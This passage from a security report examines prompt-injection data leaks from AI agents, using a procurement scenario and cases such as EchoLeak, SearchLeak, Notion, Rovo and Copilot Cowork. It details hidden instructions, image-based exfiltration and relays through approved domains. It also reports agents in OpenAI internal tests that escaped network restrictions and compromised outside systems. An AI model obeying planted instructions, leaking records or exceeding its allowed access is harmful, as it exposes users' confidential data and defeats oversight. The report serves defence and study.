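Real attempts are rarely independent, however. Some tasks may offer the attacker no opening, no matter how often the attack is repeated. In the Opus 4.6 screen-control test, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once, but the measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, which about eight independent attempts would have reached. Some targets must have been much harder than others, and roughly a fifth withstood all 200 attempts.

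Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so the success rate may rise with practice. When many organisations use the same product with the same settings, a document that works against one will probably work against others. A 1% average success rate could then mean no leaks for months followed by many in the same week.

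The company behind Bid D normally submits one document per tender, and the agency might need years to receive 100 hostile bids. But a company that practised on its own copy of the product would submit only a version that had worked. The agency's risk depends on that version's success rate, which could be far higher than the average across every version the company tried.

### Can an agency rely on the model?

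Model makers have made progress. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on an outside benchmark by Gray Swan. But on Anthropic's own coding and computer-use safety tests, it scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, a restricted model. A bidder with one chance and no way to practise would still find the best-protected agents of 2026 difficult to attack.

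*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that training and detectors can substantially reduce successful attacks, but argues against relying on them alone. The paper proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats an ordinary program, as a component that might do anything. Separate software, called a reference monitor, would check every action the model requests against explicit rules before carrying it out. If a rule forbade sending Restricted records to outside addresses, the monitor would block such an email whether it resulted from a hostile bid, a misunderstanding or the model's own error.

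Part of the paper's argument is that instructions can be ambiguous. Suppose the officer tells the agent to give Bidder A "whatever it needs to revise its offer". Even if no document were hostile, a model could reasonably conclude that this includes the ceiling. A written rule settles the question in advance, although someone still has to write the right rule. The paper also argues that a model may behave differently from one run to the next, and that an attacker can change its behaviour by changing the input.

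Researchers spent years trying to make image classifiers resist doctored pictures, but others repeatedly found ways around their defences. Based on this history and the record with language models, the paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always be able to evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. This prediction rests on past failures rather than a proof, and a new kind of model might overturn it. David C's criticism of training and marking indicates that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view of current models.

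Rules outside the model can fail too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal tests with some safeguards disabled, got around restrictions on their network access. No outside attacker was directing them. The agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages and used it to send requests to the wider internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

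The paper argues that the restrictions were incomplete because the package service could make unauthorised connections on the agents' behalf. This is a fair diagnosis, but it could excuse almost any failure of a system-level defence after the fact. A practical test is whether engineers can find such gaps before an agent does. The paper acknowledges that complete controls are difficult to build and check.

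Explicit rules do have an advantage that training has not matched. If engineers narrow the set of permitted actions and change nothing else, everything the old rules blocked stays blocked. Retraining does not guarantee this, as the drop from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 illustrates. Engineers can also read a rule and check whether the software enforces it, whereas they mostly have to test a model by attacking it.

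Model makers already combine the two approaches. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a defence made up of model alignment, isolated environments, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also supports using models to plan and interpret, as long as something independent of the model authorises the actions. The remaining disagreement is about which actions, if any, should depend on the model's judgement alone.

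The main drawback of independent checks is that they can block legitimate work. Ma and colleagues measured this with an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time, and the agent completed 46.7% of its tasks when not under attack. Their system checks whether sensitive values, such as an email's recipient, come from a source that the user's request allows. It cut the attack success rate to 0.3%, but the agent completed only 36.7% of its tasks. With three competing designs, the agent completed between 6.7% and 18.3%.

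## How have confidential records left real products?

Most of the attacks described so far ran on test agents that researchers had built. Commercial products add detectors, filters and browser rules, but security companies have extracted private data from several widely used assistants since 2025. They manipulated the assistant, then used an ordinary feature, such as images or web search, to send the data out.

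### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and Teams chats. Outsiders cannot ask it questions, but they can email an employee. In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found that one such email could make Copilot send private data to a stranger's server. The group named the attack EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* how Aim Labs got past each of Microsoft's controls.

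The email first had to turn up in one of Copilot's searches. Aim Labs did not know what employees would ask or which embedding model Copilot used, so it could not tailor the text to one query. Instead, it wrote a long email that repeated the same instructions under headings about common office topics, such as onboarding, HR questions and leave. Search software often processes long text one passage at a time, so each heading gave the email another chance to match a question. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia does not report how often. At this point, nothing separated outside email from internal files. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on published material, Reddy and Gujral (2025) class this as a violation of least privilege, the principle that a program should have no more access than its task requires.

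Microsoft also had an injection detector, XPIA, which should have kept the email from reaching the model. Aim Labs addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, and the detector let the email through.

The instructions led Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot made the selection, so Aim Labs did not need to know what the information was. Copilot could not send email by itself, as Reddy and Gujral point out, so the address had to appear in its answer to the employee.

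Microsoft's next control deleted links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the employee saw them. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to produce headings, links and pictures. In Markdown, a link's address can come directly after its text, or it can be on a separate line, connected to the text by a short reference. The software deleted only the first kind of link. An employee who clicked on the remaining link would have sent the data to the attacker.

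Aim Labs then removed the need for a click by using a picture instead of a link. The Markdown for the two is nearly the same, and the software also missed pictures written in the reference form. As soon as the answer appeared, the browser would request the picture and send the stolen data with the request.

The remaining control was the content security policy, in which a website can list the domains from which the browser may load pictures. The attacker's server was not on Copilot's list, so the browser blocked requests to it. Several of Microsoft's own domains were on the list, however, and Aim Labs looked for one that would forward a request. It found a SharePoint address that worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site, and a Teams address that worked without an invitation. The browser requested a picture from the Teams server, the Teams server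 fetched the attacker's address, and the attacker could read the data in the log of incoming requests.

The email also contained an instruction never to mention the email itself, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't list it as a source for its answer. Reddy and Gujral write that the employee would have seen something like a broken image.

Aim Labs calls EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Somebody still had to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into its context. The attack could then take anything else in that context, including the earlier conversation and any retrieved files, but not the whole mailbox. Ravia believes customers could not have prevented it by changing their settings or habits. If the procurement agent had the same weaknesses, the officer's request to compare the bids would bring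 the hostile document into its context and determine what else the attack could take.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried to fix it in April and found related problems in May. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers that month, so customers did not have to install anything. Aim Labs and Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim Security, told Goldman that five months was a very long time for such a fix, and that it took so long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft said the attack had not affected any customers.

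Reddy and Gujral expect that a stricter list of approved domains, or requiring a person's approval before the assistant uses outside content, would have prevented the leak. They do not expect that labelling outside text or scanning outgoing data would have been enough. These are judgements, since they did not reproduce the attack. They also suggest answering internal questions from internal sources alone unless the user asks for outside material. That rule would suit an employee who asks about the holiday policy, but it would not help the procurement officer, whose task requires the assistant to read outside bids.

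### Relays through approved domains

A content security policy controls which servers the browser contacts but not what those servers do next, so it didn't stop the leak through the Teams address.

Suppose the agency's chat window loads pictures only from the agency's own domain and its main software supplier's domain. The supplier runs a preview service that fetches any web address it is given. The instructions in Bid D lead the agent to include a picture in its answer. The picture's address starts with the supplier's domain and contains a second address, on the bidder's server, that ends in 480000. The browser finds the supplier's domain on the list of allowed domains and sends the request. The supplier's service then fetches the second address, so the figure appears in the bidder's log even though the browser never contacted the bidder's server.

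The approved list therefore covers the domains written on it and every address that their servers will fetch on request. If one approved server will fetch any address, the list in effect covers the whole web. The allow-list in Rahman and Kim's experiment did not have this problem because their mock-up tools sent nothing to real servers.

Security engineers knew about this weakness, called server-side request forgery, well before AI agents. It appeared in Copilot again a year after EchoLeak. *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June by the data security company Varonis, describes an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. This time the relay was Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose domain was on the approved list. To find pictures similar to a given one, Bing fetches that picture from whatever address the user supplies.

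In SearchLeak, the attacker sent the victim a link to Copilot's search page, with instructions written into the part of the address that normally holds a search query. When the victim clicked, Copilot carried out the instructions as though the victim had typed them. A detector that screened only retrieved documents would have missed the instructions because they arrived in the link. Phishing filters did not help either, since the link led to a genuine Microsoft site.

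In the demonstration, Copilot found an email and put its subject line into the address of a picture. A subject line alone can be useful to an attacker because many services put one-time security codes there. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web code in an answer into harmless text, but it ran only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the picture by then. Varonis recommends cleaning the output as the browser displays it, and checking approved lists for domains that fetch addresses supplied by users. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it.

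An approved domain can also leak data without fetching anything, if strangers can store data on it. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack on the email assistant Superhuman by PromptArmor, a company that assesses the risks of AI products. The assistant's approved list included docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form. As Willison explains, Google Forms saves data included in a requested address, so loading a "picture" from that domain could fill in the attacker's form. The attacker then read the victim's emails among the responses. Superhuman quickly repaired the flaw.

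Copilot's approved list similarly covered every SharePoint site, including one that an attacker had set up. Large domains make poor entries on an approved list because people other than the domain's owner can receive data there.

Relays can also let data out of a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent can run code without reaching untrusted sites. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes this problem in Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a user's Microsoft email, files and chats. A service outside the sandbox copied files between the sandbox and the user's storage, and it accepted a web address as the source of a file. PromptArmor found that a script inside the sandbox could give this service any address. The script could fetch commands from the attacker's server, run them, and send back the results as part of the next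 address.

The user in PromptArmor's demonstration asked Cowork to check a contract against a proposal for inconsistencies, a task much like comparing bids with a ceiling. The malicious script arrived in a skill, a package of instructions and code that users can download and add to the agent. It produced a complete report on the documents while the attacker read the user's email. Pressing the stop button did not end the attack, because the script kept running in the background. The attack relied mostly on ordinary malicious code, although PromptArmor writes that a prompt injection could have exploited the same weakness. OpenAI's agents had escaped their network restrictions in a similar way, through the package service described earlier.

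### Search and browsing tools

An agent that can open web pages can leak records directly, without a relay. Notion, an application for shared notes and databases, introduced agents with version 3.0 in September 2025. Within days, the security company CodeIntegrity showed that a PDF could make an agent leak a client list.

The PDF looked like a customer feedback report but contained instructions in white text on a white background. When a user asked for a summary, the agent followed the hidden instructions. It collected clients' names, companies and revenue from another file, joined them into a web address, and submitted the address through its search tool. Schneier on Security reproduces part of the hidden text, which presents the attacker's server as one of the company's internal systems. The most successful pages in the Framing Gap experiment used a similar disguise.

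The Notion agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025). That model had a perfect score in Rall and colleagues' tests, but it failed in a real product against a differently worded attack. One demonstration is not enough to establish how often it would fail.

Notion responded by extending its detectors to cover instructions hidden in attachments. It also began requiring a user's approval before an agent opened a link that was suspicious or that the model had composed. Administrators can now turn off web access altogether.

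That option protects an organisation only if it removes every tool that can reach the web. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* examines Rovo, an agent that works in Atlassian products including Jira, where teams track tasks as tickets, and Confluence, where they keep documents. An administrator could disable web search for the whole organisation, but Rovo kept the tool for opening search results. A hostile file could still make Rovo add text from tickets and documents to the attacker's web address and open the resulting link.

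In the demonstration, the user had uploaded a guide found online and asked Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo did so without asking for approval. When the user later reopened the chat, it contained the suggested changes but no sign of the leak. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May and received a case number. It published its findings more than two months later, after several unanswered follow-ups, while the flaw was still open. Barring the agent from opening web addresses it had composed would have stopped this attack, but an agent can still spell out data by choosing which existing links to open.

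### Approval that comes too late or not at all

Several of these products ask the user to approve risky actions. Approval can prevent a leak only if the software asks about the action that sends the data and waits for the answer.

PromptArmor disclosed a separate case in January 2026. Its *Notion AI* attributes the leak to Notion saving the AI's changes to a document before the user had approved them. hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026), a short summary of the demonstration, describes the attack. A resume with hidden instructions led the AI to update a hiring tracker and insert a picture whose address contained the tracker's text. Notion asked whether the user trusted the outside address, but the browser had already requested the picture, so rejecting the change did not prevent the leak. PromptArmor's report had reached an outside company that screens such reports for Notion. Notion acted once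 it learned of the problem, and its fix was in use by 8 January.

The procurement officer would face the same problem if the agent's draft email to a bidder contained a picture. Displaying the draft could send the ceiling to the bidder, even if the officer reviewed the email and decided not to send it.

Microsoft's documentation stated that Copilot Cowork would ask for permission before it sent an email or posted a Teams message. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that the agent sent messages to the user's own account without asking. These messages can leak data even though they go only to the user, because they can contain images from outside sites, which the user's software requests when the user opens the message.

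PromptArmor planted instructions in a skill for preparing a weekly review, telling the agent, Cowork, that an outside service would create previews of the week's documents. To get the previews, Cowork created download links for the user's files and put them into the addresses of images in a Teams message. The attacker received the links as soon as the user opened the message, and anyone with a link could download the whole file. Cowork's record of its work did not show the message's harmful content.

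The attack worked in all five trials, and PromptArmor also confirmed it on Claude Opus 4.7, one of the stronger models available at the time. Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly and leaked more files than the models Cowork selected by default. Five trials is a small sample, however, and an attack that worked only 55% of the time would succeed in all five about one time in 20.

PromptArmor described the missing approval as a design risk rather than a bug, and reported no fix. Administrators could block downloads from chosen sites or of files with a particular sensitivity label, which shows a file's classification. But this would also stop users from printing the affected files or opening them in desktop applications such as Word.

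| Case | Entry point | Data reached | Outbound channel | What the user did | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email from an outsider | Anything in Copilot's context | Picture, relayed by Teams | Asked an ordinary question | May 2025 |
| Notion, PDF summary | PDF with hidden text | Client list | Web search tool | Uploaded the file and asked for a summary | Wider detection and link approval, September 2025 |
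| Notion, page edit | Resume with hidden text | Hiring tracker | Picture in the edited page | Uploaded the file | By 8 January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Link to a Microsoft site | Email, calendar and files | Picture, relayed by Bing | Clicked the link | By 15 June 2026 |
| Cowork, messages | Skill found online | The user's files | Picture in a message to the user | Added the skill, asked for a review, opened the message | None reported |
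| Cowork, file service | Script in a skill | Email, files, chats and connected services | File-copying service | Added the skill and used it | By 19 August 2026 |
| Rovo | File with hidden text | Jira tickets and Confluence documents | Tool for opening web addresses | Uploaded the file and asked for help with tickets | None more than two months after the report |

In most of these demonstrations, users brought the hostile file into the product themselves. A procurement office can't avoid this by being more careful, because bidders deliver the files and the officer has a duty to consider them.

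In four of the seven cases, the data left through pictures loaded from outside addresses. Not displaying such pictures would have prevented all four leaks, with little effect on a bid comparison. It would not have stopped the leaks through Notion's search tool, Rovo's browsing tool or Cowork's file service.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Security researchers carried out all the attacks above to demonstrate a flaw. To find out what real attackers were doing, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. According to Google's April 2026 report, software first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, then Google's Gemini model assessed the purpose of each match, and finally people reviewed the results.

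Most of the initial matches were harmless, often because they came from articles about prompt injection. Among the rest, Google found jokes, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and text meant to keep AI agents away. A few pages contained commands to delete a user's files. Only a small number were meant to steal data, and they were crude. Google's example was a website author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

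The number of malicious injections Google found in the archive rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the counts, so the rise could represent a handful of pages or thousands. The archive omits most social media and anything behind a login, and it cannot contain private email or tender documents. Google also searched for familiar phrases, so it would probably have missed a public page with text like the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI and was written as an ordinary office message.

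In the same month, the security company Forcepoint drew a more alarming conclusion from similar evidence. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes injections on ten live websites and says attackers have "actively weaponized" the technique. One page contained complete directions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Another included a request for a secret API key, which gives a program access to a service.

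Not all the examples support that conclusion. The text with a request for an API key also included an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term for the hidden answer in hacking contests, so the page may have been part of a puzzle. Other injections were instructions to write a poem about corn or use the word "cows" repeatedly. Sewani shows that the text was on the pages, but not that an agent obeyed it or that anyone lost money or data. Sewani suspects organised tools because several sites had similar wording, but people could equally have copied a well-known joke.

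Two other reports give better evidence of criminal intent, though the schemes they describe were attempts at fraud, not at stealing confidential records. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes a page that advertised military glasses with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page contained hidden instructions for any AI system that reviewed advertisements to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working against a review system in use. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that Zscaler, another security company, found sites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

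By the summer, criminals were advertising tools that did target records. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes offers on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month (covered on 30 July in Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. One sample PDF looked like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement but contained an instruction to send all spreadsheets to an outside address. A virus-scanning service did not flag it, because the file contained no malicious code. An agency that scanned the bids it received only for viruses would also miss such a file.

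An attack through the calendar tool requires even less action from the victim, because some calendars add an invitation automatically. An assistant that summarises the week's meetings may then read its hidden text before the user has accepted the invitation.

Whoever placed these advertisements expects to find buyers, but the advertisements are not evidence that the tools work. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would even read the instruction in the sample PDF, given its position in the file. It also notes that most reports of prompt injection still come from researchers rather than from observed attacks. It suspects that criminals have had little reason to change their methods because deceiving people still works so well.

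### What the absence of confirmed thefts means

Google and Sewani identify no organisation that lost confidential records to a planted instruction. Proofpoint describes tools for sale but no victims, and Microsoft reported no victims of EchoLeak. This is encouraging, but such a theft would be hard to notice. EchoLeak would have looked like a broken picture, and its traffic went to a Microsoft domain that the company's software contacts all the time. Rovo's chat history contained no trace of the attack. An agency whose price ceiling leaked might notice only that bidders had stopped lowering their offers.

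The demonstrations cannot show how often thefts occur. A disclosed flaw shows that an attack worked against one version of one product. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many products the researchers tested and how many attempts failed, and researchers seldom report failed attacks. Most of the evidence also comes from companies that sell protection against these attacks, including Aim Security, Varonis and Forcepoint, and they benefit when the danger looks large.

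Despite that interest, the reported flaws are credible. Microsoft and Notion confirmed and repaired most of those in their products. The only evidence for the Rovo flaw is PromptArmor's account and the case number that Atlassian assigned. The security companies' broader claims about how common or sophisticated real attacks have become deserve more caution, because no software maker has to check them.

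Scans of the public web are also a poor way to judge the danger from a bidder. Someone who plants instructions on a website has to hope that an agent with access to something valuable visits and follows them. The company behind Bid D knows that the agency holds a price limit, knows roughly when someone will read its document, and could gain almost $50,000 by learning that limit. A tool to hide its instructions would cost only $150 a month.

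## Why do access rights and classification labels stop only some leaks?

The agency's document store already keeps Restricted records, including the price ceiling, from outsiders and most agency staff, and it can apply the same controls to an agent's searches. These controls protect the ceiling in many sessions, but not in the officer's.

### What an access filter removes

An access filter is software between the document store and the model. When the agent searches, the filter identifies the person using it and checks every record that the search might return. The person needs permission to open the record, usually through a role or a team. They also need a clearance, the highest classification level they may read, at least as high as the record's label. For a user *u* with clearance *C*(*u*) and a record *d* at level *L*(*d*), the records that remain are

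$$A(u)=\{d : u \text{ has permission to open } d \text{ and } L(d)\le C(u)\}$$

The table applies both checks to three employees.

| Record | Officer: tender team, Restricted clearance | Clerk: tender team, Internal clearance | Lawyer: another team, Restricted clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender notice (Public) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bids A to E (Internal) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Price ceiling (Restricted) | Yes | No | No |

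Özgür and Uygun (2024), in *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications*, propose this design for companies and for bodies such as NATO. Most databases that search by meaning can filter by role and level during the search, so the design works with any model. A retrieval filter cannot remove what a model has already learned, so for models trained on an organisation's own documents, they suggest training a separate component for each combination of role and level, or 20 components for four roles and five levels. They write that the design prevents leakage, but they report no experiments, and the design controls only what information the model can use.

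The filter works even if the model does not recognise an attack. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to check that the bids are complete. The agent reads the instructions in Bid D and may obey them by searching for the price limit, but the filter will not return it, however the bidder words the instructions.

### The two Bell-LaPadula rules

Around 1973, D.E. Bell and L. LaPadula of the Mitre Corporation published a formal model of a secure operating system. The model has one rule for reading and one for writing. *Automated Proof of Bell-LaPadula Security Properties* (Cristiá and Rossi, 2020) restates both in modern notation.

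- **The read rule:** a program may read a record only if its clearance is at least as high as the record's level.
- **The write rule:** a program that reads a record may not write to any place with a lower level.

For a program *s* that reads a record *r* and writes to a destination *w*, the rules require

$$L(r)\le C(s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad L(r)\le L(w)$$

The American military's policy for classified documents contained only the read rule. Cristiá and Rossi explain that computers made the write rule necessary. An operating system can check each request to open a file, but it cannot follow what a program does with the text afterwards. A program with a secret file open for reading and a less secret one open for writing could copy text from the first to the second without failing any check. Bell and LaPadula therefore prohibited programs from having both files open in this way, whether or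 not they copy anything.

An agent creates the same difficulty because the store can check each retrieval but cannot determine which parts of the context influenced an email. The write rule also needs to be stricter for an agent. In the original model, it covers only the files a program has open at the same time, so a program can close a secret file and then write to a less secret one. An agent's context keeps the text it has retrieved, so the rule has to cover everything still in the context and any notes the agent has saved.

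Security researchers now generally prefer a 1982 standard called non-interference, which requires that secret data not affect anything an observer without clearance can see. But the two older rules are enough to locate the failure in the procurement example.

### The officer's clearance and the hostile bid

The officer belongs to the tender team and has Restricted clearance, so the filter correctly admits the ceiling. It also admits Bid D, because the bid is Internal and the officer needs it. The labels show how secret a record is but don't indicate how much to trust its author.

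If the agent then follows the instructions in Bid D and requests a web address ending in 480000, it sends Restricted information to an outsider's server. Every retrieval followed the read rule, but the web request broke the write rule. The filter does not check web requests, and during retrieval it checked only the officer's rights, not the bidder's.

A stricter filter could remove the ceiling or the bid, but the officer needs both for the comparison. Enforcing the write rule would stop the leak, but once the agent has read the ceiling, the rule would also block a harmless email to a bidder about a delivery date. The agency would need a way for an authorised person to approve such messages.

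An agent can break the write rule without any attacker. Microsoft's Channel Agent answers questions in a Teams channel, where all members can read the reply. According to Microsoft, it checks the access rights of the person who asks but not those of the other members, so it may summarise a file that some members cannot open. Microsoft warns the person who asks that this can happen, and administrators can turn the agent off.

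### When filtering is enough

A filter can prevent such leaks if it considers everyone who might receive the agent's output. For people *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, including the user and anyone who can observe an outbound channel, the agent may retrieve only the records that all of them may read:

$$A(p_1)\cap A(p_2)\cap\dots\cap A(p_n)$$

For example, the agency could run an agent that answers companies' questions about the tender notice. This agent could email anyone, so it would be allowed to retrieve only Public records. Planted instructions might still make it send a wrong answer, but they could not make it reveal the ceiling, because the ceiling would never enter its context. Users would also have to keep confidential details out of their requests.

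An agent that reads Restricted records can meet the same condition if only cleared staff can see its output. The agency must then identify every channel through which data can leave. EchoLeak sent data out through an image in an answer meant for one employee, so a chat window that loads external images is not private.

Removing the ceiling would not be enough for an agent that can email the bidders, because Bidder D could use its bid to request Bid A's price instead. Bell and LaPadula's model can deal with this through categories, need-to-know keywords attached to each record alongside its level. The write rule then also requires the destination to have every category of the records the agent has read. If each bid has its own category, and Bidder D's mailbox may receive only Internal material in category D, the rule bars the agent from emailing Bidder D after it has read Bid A.

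| What the agent has read | Combined level and categories | May it email Bidder D? |
|---|---|---|
| Tender notice | Public, no category | Yes |
| Tender notice and Bid D | Internal, D | Yes |
| Bids A and D | Internal, A and D | No, the mailbox lacks category A |
| Bid D and the ceiling | Restricted, D | No, the level is too high |

The agency could therefore use a separate agent for each company's correspondence. The agent writing to Bidder D would have only Bid D and the public notice in its context, so the planted instructions could not make it leak anything valuable. The agency would still have to do the comparison with the ceiling elsewhere.

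### Which Copilot features honour labels

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses the access rights of the person who asks, and Microsoft tells administrators that it can respond with any data that person has permission to access. An organisation can also use a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, which sets rules for handling sensitive data, to stop Copilot from processing files and emails with chosen sensitivity labels.

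Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, explains that such a policy does not change who can open a file, but Copilot should not use the file's contents. If the agency blocked Restricted files this way, the ceiling would not be in the agent's context, so instructions in Bid D could not make the agent leak it. The officer would then have to compare the prices by hand.

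The policy does not cover everything that Copilot can read. The table summarises Microsoft's documentation.

| Material | Treatment of its label |
|---|---|
| Files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage | The policy can block the contents, but the file may still appear as a citation |
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored elsewhere | The policy can block the contents since an update in 2026 |
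| Emails | The policy can block those sent since 1 January 2025 |
| Calendar invitations | The policy does not cover them |
| Files uploaded with a request | The policy does not scan their contents |
| Teams chats and meetings | Copilot does not recognise labels that protect them |
| Data from outside services connected to Copilot Chat | Copilot Chat does not recognise its labels |
| Files summarised by Channel Agent | The policy cannot block them |

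An update closed a considerable gap by extending the policy to files on users' own devices. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced the change, and Microsoft (2026) listed it as launched by 17 July.

Citations can still leak a secret if it appears in a file's name. A file called "Scanning ceiling 480k" would reveal the figure even if Copilot never opened it.

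Administrators can also give a label a setting that stops Office applications from sending a file's contents to Copilot. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) recommends this setting for highly sensitive files that are not kept together in one protected site. However, Bertram quotes Microsoft's warning that the contents remain available to Copilot in Teams and Copilot Chat.

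A label gives stronger protection if it also encrypts the file, because it can then let people view the file without giving them the right to copy its text, which Copilot needs to make a summary. Microsoft lists exceptions, although Bertram writes that this blocks summaries everywhere. In the Edge browser, for example, Copilot can use encrypted text from the open tab even if the user lacks the right to copy it, unless the organisation also applies data loss prevention (DLP) there.

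New policies may not work immediately. Microsoft states that changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, found that two new kinds of policy took days, even though the administration page showed them as in place.

One of those policies filters by origin instead of secrecy, stopping Copilot from using email sent from outside the organisation, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026). If it works as intended, it would keep out a message like the one in EchoLeak. The policy is still a preview and is off by default, with general release scheduled for February 2027, according to Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*. It would not help the procurement officer much, because it would block any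 bids that arrive by email and would not apply to a bid saved as a file in the document store.

### The Copilot fault of early 2026

Even where a policy applies, the software may fail to enforce it. On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, even though policies should have prevented this. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in its advisory of 3 February, attributed the fault (CW1226324) to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to work correctly.

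By 10 February Microsoft was distributing a fix. The company did not say how many customers the fault affected, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* (2026).

According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson said the bug gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. The emails were the users' own, and Microsoft said its access controls had remained intact, but it acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded those emails.

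This account is plausible, and it means the read rule was not broken. But customers had set up the policy to keep these emails away from the model even when the user was entitled to read them. Once a confidential email was in the context, a hostile document in the same context could have contained instructions to send it out. Neither Microsoft's statement nor the press reports mention such an attack.

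The policy was supposed to cover the emails, but a coding error prevented it from working. Petri attributes the fault to a wider problem, that Microsoft's products enforce labels unevenly. Enforcement does differ between products, but that does not explain this fault.

Customers can check for this kind of failure themselves. After the fix, a writer at Microsoft 365 for IT Pros sent a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. An agency could put similar test messages in every folder and repeat the questions after each software update.

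### Missing labels and old permissions

A rule that blocks Restricted files has no effect on a file without a label. Administrators can set a default label for a SharePoint library, but files that were already there stay unlabelled until somebody changes them. *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest* (Redmond, 2026) describes a new policy that labels these older files. Each organisation can have only one such policy, covering at most ten sites. Microsoft also plans to let organisations exclude sensitive files from Copilot Cowork's answers even if the files have no label. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date.

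A wrong label can be just as harmful. If someone puts an Internal label on the minutes of the meeting that set the ceiling, the clerk's agent can retrieve the figure from the minutes, even though the filter still protects the ceiling record.

A single mislabelled copy is enough to expose the information, so high overall labelling accuracy can be misleading. Suppose ten documents mention the ceiling, and each has a 95% chance of being labelled correctly. If the errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one copy is available to people without Restricted clearance.

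Checking a random sample of records would help the agency estimate how many of its labels are wrong, but a sample with no errors could still leave wrong labels undetected. If 1% of the labels in a store of 100,000 records were wrong, a random sample of 300 would miss all 1,000 errors about one time in 20.

Permissions can also be too broad. Bertram gives the example of an analyst who can open a library of highly confidential board papers because somebody gave a project group access to it three years ago. The analyst might never have found the papers by browsing, but when the analyst asks about the latest quarter, Copilot may summarise them because the analyst's permission is still valid.

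Permissions a user no longer needs also increase how much data a hostile document can expose, because the agent can search everything the user can open. If the procurement officer kept access to another department's tenders after changing jobs, instructions in Bid D could direct the agent to retrieve those prices too.

Microsoft advises organisations to deal with overshared and outdated data when they prepare for Copilot. They can also use Restricted Content Discovery to hide whole sites from Copilot. This helps when sensitive files are all in one place, but many organisations have them scattered across ordinary folders.

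### Labels lost in summaries

An agent also creates new documents. Suppose the officer's agent writes a memo stating that Bid D is $50,000 below the ceiling, and saves it without a label in a folder that the whole tender team can open. Anyone who knows that Bid D offers $430,000 can work out the ceiling. If the clerk's agent later retrieves the memo, its filter will let the memo through because it has no Restricted label. The officer's agent broke the write rule when it saved the memo, so the read rule can no longer protect the figure.

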